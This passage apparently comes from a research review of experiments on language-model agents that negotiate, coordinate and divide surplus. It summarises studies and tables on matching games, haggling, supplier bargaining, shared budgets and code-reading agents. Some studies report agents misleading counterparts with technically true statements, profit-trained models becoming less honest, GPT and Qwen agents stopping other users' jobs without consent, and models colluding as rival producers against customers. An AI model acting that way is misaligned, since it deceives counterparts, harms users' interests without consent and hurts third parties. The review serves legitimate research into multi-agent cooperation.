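The models match each other's answers about as often as people who are trying to match. But trying raises people's match rate a lot and the models' rate hardly at all, which suggests that the models agree mostly because similar training gave them similar habits. The table compares each model only with others from its own family, which raises the models' match rates. When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from three families, people did clearly better than the models on the Nottingham questions.

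When asked to match on one of the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, models often chose 1979 because it is the only prime number, while people preferred 2000. Mixing people with GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, lowered the matching score by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham compared with people alone.

More reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss has low, medium and high reasoning settings, and it sometimes did worse on the higher ones. The model would write a long rationale and then choose the first option listed, even though each copy saw the options in a random order. That rule would work perfectly if both copies saw the same order, which transparent agents could arrange.

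Similarity is also a handicap when agents have to do different things. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to spread out to complete eight jobs. Groups using a model called Sol completed 6.0 jobs on average. This fell to 5.1 when all nine agents were given the same number in their prompts, and rose to 7.25 when each was given a different number. Two copies of one model have the same problem in a negotiation when both hold out.

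### Dividing discs

Aharon and colleagues also tested the Bargaining Table, a game in which the players' interests conflict. Two players occupy squares on a nine-by-nine board with several discs on it. Without communicating, each assigns every disc to one player or the other. If both assign a disc to the same player, that player gets its value; otherwise, both lose 20 percent of its value.

The next table gives total points over ten boards, whose discs were worth about 104 points altogether. The second player's moves always came from recorded games between students.

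| How the first player chooses | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| As students did | 23.8 | 27.6 |
| Language model | 29.1 | 31.7 |
| Each disc to the nearer player | 31.7 | 33.9 |
| Claims every disc | 37.5 | −11.1 |

Replacing a student with a model made both sides better off. A fixed rule that requires no intelligence, giving each disc to the nearer player, did better still. The greedy strategy earned the most for the player using it because the students conceded so many discs, but two greedy players would lose 20.8 each. The model was a good partner, but a designer who cared only about their own points and expected opponents like these students would have chosen the greedy strategy.

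Using a larger model mainly helped the student. Replacing GPT-oss-20B with GPT-oss-120B left the model's own average score at 28.5 and raised the student's from 18.8 to 32.0. Telling the larger model to maximise its own payoff slightly reduced both scores, and telling it to maximise the joint payoff slightly raised both. Here too, more reasoning made little difference.

These players could see every disc's value in common units, and they had an obvious rule based on distance. The game shows that models can follow such a hint when interests conflict, as people partly can, but it doesn't show what models do without a hint.

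### Haggling over a price

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) had models negotiate against copies of themselves, mainly over cheap goods such as rice, soap and tuna. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller simultaneously sent a message and a price. If the buyer's bid met or exceeded the seller's asking price, they traded at the midpoint.

The Nash solution here is the price halfway between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept. The table shows the buyer's average share of the surplus over 80 negotiations per condition, counting failed ones as zero.

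| Model | Both know both limits | Only the seller knows both | Only the buyer knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 58% | 35% |

In the full-information condition, which is the closest to transparent agents, every model's division differed from the Nash solution by at most about 7 percent of the surplus. At least 97.5 percent of talks succeeded in every condition.

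In the other two columns, the side that knew less got more, the reverse of what standard theory predicts. In about two thirds of these negotiations, the uninformed agent opened with a price beyond the other side's true limit. The informed agent made a more moderate opening offer and conceded more. It also tried to mislead, typically with statements that were technically true, but this gained it little. Not knowing the other side's limit seems to have worked rather like a commitment, because an agent that doesn't know its demand is impossible has no reason to moderate it.

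The full-information results fit the Nash solution, but its main rivals can also give the midpoint in a problem like this one. A model that splits the difference would pass the test without following any of these solutions.

Training can also move models away from an even split. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its profit, and it became a stronger but less honest bargainer. When they trained buyer and seller together, the pair settled on prices that favoured the seller, and their total gain was smaller than that of the untrained models.

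Yielding quickly isn't a safe policy either. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,000 negotiations among five leading models that didn't know each other's limits. The best performer opened far above cost, then made measured concessions, and won the largest share of the surplus and the most deals. As a buyer, the most accommodating model won the smallest share and the fewest deals. In the training experiments, imitating good negotiations roughly doubled a model's share but led it to close fewer deals. A second stage of training by trial and error brought the number of deals back up but lost some of the share.

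### The provider and the prompt

A firm that buys an agent also gets its tendency to settle on a particular split. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who privately knew the level of demand bargained with a seller over a quantity and a payment. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, buyers averaged 40 percent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen models.

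Suppose A is the buyer in the three-plan example and these shares are the weights in the weighted Nash solution. OpenAI's models would choose the middle plan, (40, 40), Google's would choose (50, 33.3), and Alibaba's would choose (70, 20). The choice of provider would then matter more to A than the choice between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, which differ by only 7 points. The analogy is loose because the supply-chain game has private information and Alibaba's Qwen models varied widely, from 53 to 91 percent.

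More capable models created more value and accepted fewer contracts that lost money for one side. The weakest group accepted such a contract in 19.2 percent of negotiations, and the strongest group never did. But more capable models didn't reliably win a larger share against another provider's model. For example, Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27 percent of the surplus when it sold to other providers' models.

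The models reached agreement in 98.9 percent of negotiations and captured 95.4 percent of the possible surplus before counting delay. But they took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium. At the discount rates in the experiment, the delay reduced the surplus by 21 to 34 percent.

Those discount rates had the strongest effect on the split. The prompt told both agents how patient each was, and these settings account for 90 percent of the variation in shares that the experiment's design explains. More patient agents got larger shares, as in Rubinstein's model. When a firm delegates, though, it can write any level of patience into the prompt, however patient it really is. Liang and Xu treat this as a tool for the firm, but for the other side it is another case of a designer giving an agent preferences that its principal doesn't have.

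The negotiation format also affects the split. When Liang and Xu removed chat and allowed only numerical offers, GPT-5-mini's buyer share rose from 42 to 51 percent, which suggests that its splits don't reflect a settled idea of fairness.

### Are models fairer than people?

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviews 15 comparisons between models and people in strategic games. Models tended to be fairer, more cooperative, or closer to equilibrium than people. In one study, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65 percent of one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, compared with 37 percent for people.

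These tendencies conflict in the Ultimatum Game, where a model can't become fairer and move closer to equilibrium at the same time. Equilibrium here means what purely selfish, fully rational players would do, which is to offer almost nothing and accept almost anything. This is different from the Nash bargaining solution. One study in Teo's review found that models with stronger reasoning offered splits closer to the selfish prediction than to human behaviour. If that pattern holds, newer models may be less generous than older ones. However, Teo could rarely extract comparable effect sizes, and many of the studies used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

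The exception in the review is Battle of the Sexes, the game closest to dividing a surplus, where models did worse than people.

Cooperation between models can also be unfair to third parties. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that models tended to cooperate when they could, including in a game where they acted as rival producers, who gain at their customers' expense when they cooperate in that way.

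### One agent for each user

In most of these experiments, two agents bargain openly, but many real conflicts over a surplus will be less explicit, as when several people's agents draw on one budget. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent acting for every user with teams in which each user had their own agent. The numbers are percentages of the best achievable outcome for the group.

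| Shared resource | Model | One agent for everyone | Separate agents that can talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic appointments | Claude Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

With the computing budget, agents that couldn't talk did far worse, at 7 percent for Opus 5 and 2 percent for Sonnet 5.

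Much of the loss came from agents that did nothing rather than from disagreement about fairness. As computing teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent. GPT and Qwen agents instead stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, whereas Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, but the score measures the group's total, which can rise even when individual users lose out.

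A common rule closed much of the gap. In the code queue, agents reached 97 percent when they knew the release manager's order of priority and a leader told the last user to drop out. Opus 5 agents did about as well without the leader. In the clinic, a stricter booking procedure and instructions to act on relevant information raised Opus 5 teams from 71 to 95 percent, above the single agent. The models could follow a shared rule well enough, but they didn't come up with one on their own. In these settings someone had the authority to supply the rule, but two rival firms may not have anyone with that authority.

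### Agents trained on different ideas of fairness

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* directly tested the problem facing A's and B's designers, but with small learning agents instead of language models. Each agent learned by trial and error alongside a training partner. Some learned to maximise a welfare function, a formula that scores outcomes for the group, such as the sum of the payoffs or a version of that sum that penalises inequality. The researchers then paired agents from separate training runs.

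Agents that had trained separately usually cooperated in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They did worse in a repeated, asymmetric version of the game Bach or Stravinsky, and in a coin-collecting game where one agent gains more from cooperating. In those two games, agents trained separately on the same welfare function did slightly worse than agents trained together, and agents trained separately on different welfare functions did much worse.

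The coin game shows how two agents can end up in a feud even when both follow impartial standards. An agent that cares about inequality thinks the worse-off player should sometimes take a coin alone to catch up. An agent that maximises the total sees this as cheating and retaliates.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* also tested a more flexible agent, which has a list of acceptable welfare functions. If its opponent seems to be following a different function from the one it is using, the agent draws again from its list, and it punishes only real defection. Cooperation improved significantly, even when only one of the two agents was flexible. But like any program that accepts several deals, a flexible agent gives way to an opponent that accepts only its own favourite deal.

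The researchers suggested that future agents might learn to discuss which principles or axioms to use. Later language-model experiments haven't quite tested this. The closest are Liang and Xu's pairings of models from different providers, in which separately trained models with different habits had to agree. The models could exchange offers, and talks rarely failed in the study as a whole. Their different habits mainly affected who gained. This is better than open conflict, but the more stubborn model gains more, which gives firms a reason to choose stubborn models.

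Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, propose acting earlier, when firms choose their agents. In one invented example, firm 1 wants the agents to negotiate in ordinary language and firm 2 wants a structured format. A shared format gives 5 to the firm that prefers it and 3 to the other, while a mismatch gives each firm −2. If the firms choose independently, there is an equilibrium in which both randomise, and their combined payoff then averages 1.8, compared with 8 under a shared format.

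A mediator could toss a coin to choose a format and recommend it to both firms, and neither would gain by ignoring the recommendation. It could also promise a bonus of 8 to any firm that chooses ordinary language when the other doesn't. Both firms would then choose ordinary language, so the mediator would never have to pay. The same methods could select a bargaining rule, but the mediator would have to decide which rule to favour, or which rules to toss the coin between.

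### Agents that can read each other's strategies

There is much less evidence about transparent agents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether models understand code and also had them write programs to play against each other. In each of ten rounds, Kimi-K2 wrote a program that received the opponent's code. Before writing its next program, the model could also read the opponent's previous one. The researchers prompted some agents to maximise their payoffs, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where useful.

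The programs examined the opponent's code most in the first round and much less afterwards. The model still adapted to its opponent, but between rounds, by rewriting its program in response to what had happened. Firms that deal with each other repeatedly might do the same, but two designers who submit programs only once have no earlier rounds to learn from.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated what would happen if the more successful types of agent became more common. In a coin-collecting game, the pure payoff maximisers took over. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of honest agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable.

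Glass, whose tournament used strategies written in ordinary English, also found two strategies with conflicting norms. The cooperation coalition takes everything from anyone who would share with exploiters. Chivalry treats others as they would treat someone who always shares. Both are willing to cooperate and can read each other, but they take everything from each other because the coalition would exploit those who always share, whom chivalry protects. In a simulation with strong selection, the coalition's norm prevailed from about 80 percent of random starting populations and chivalry's from the other 20 percent.

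Models can also interpret the same strategy differently. Glass had three models judge all 81 pairings of nine strategies, and they were unanimous on 76. That is impressive agreement for strategies written in plain English, but if A and B used different models to interpret each other's strategies, a small misreading could turn a deal into a refusal.

Other projects are moving towards richer settings. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) develops agents that infer what an opponent's code means and respond to that, without needing a formal proof about the code. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) introduces CT-Bench, a test in which self-interested agents bargain over several resources and can commit to contracts. Contracts written as code would make a deal enforceable, but they don't show how each agent decides what to demand.

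None of the experiments with mutually readable strategies tests an asymmetric division. Both of Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's games are symmetric, and Glass's players could only share equally or take everything. No published test seems to have models write programs that read each other's code and then choose among efficient deals that favour different sides.

The three-plan example would make a simple test. Models from different providers would each write one program, knowing all the payoffs and with access to shared lotteries. Researchers would then repeat the test with B's numbers doubled. If the programs aim for equal numbers, their target should move from (40, 40) to about (57, 29) in the original units. If they follow the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the target should not change. A third version could state the gains in dollars, to see whether a common scale makes the models' choices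 converge.
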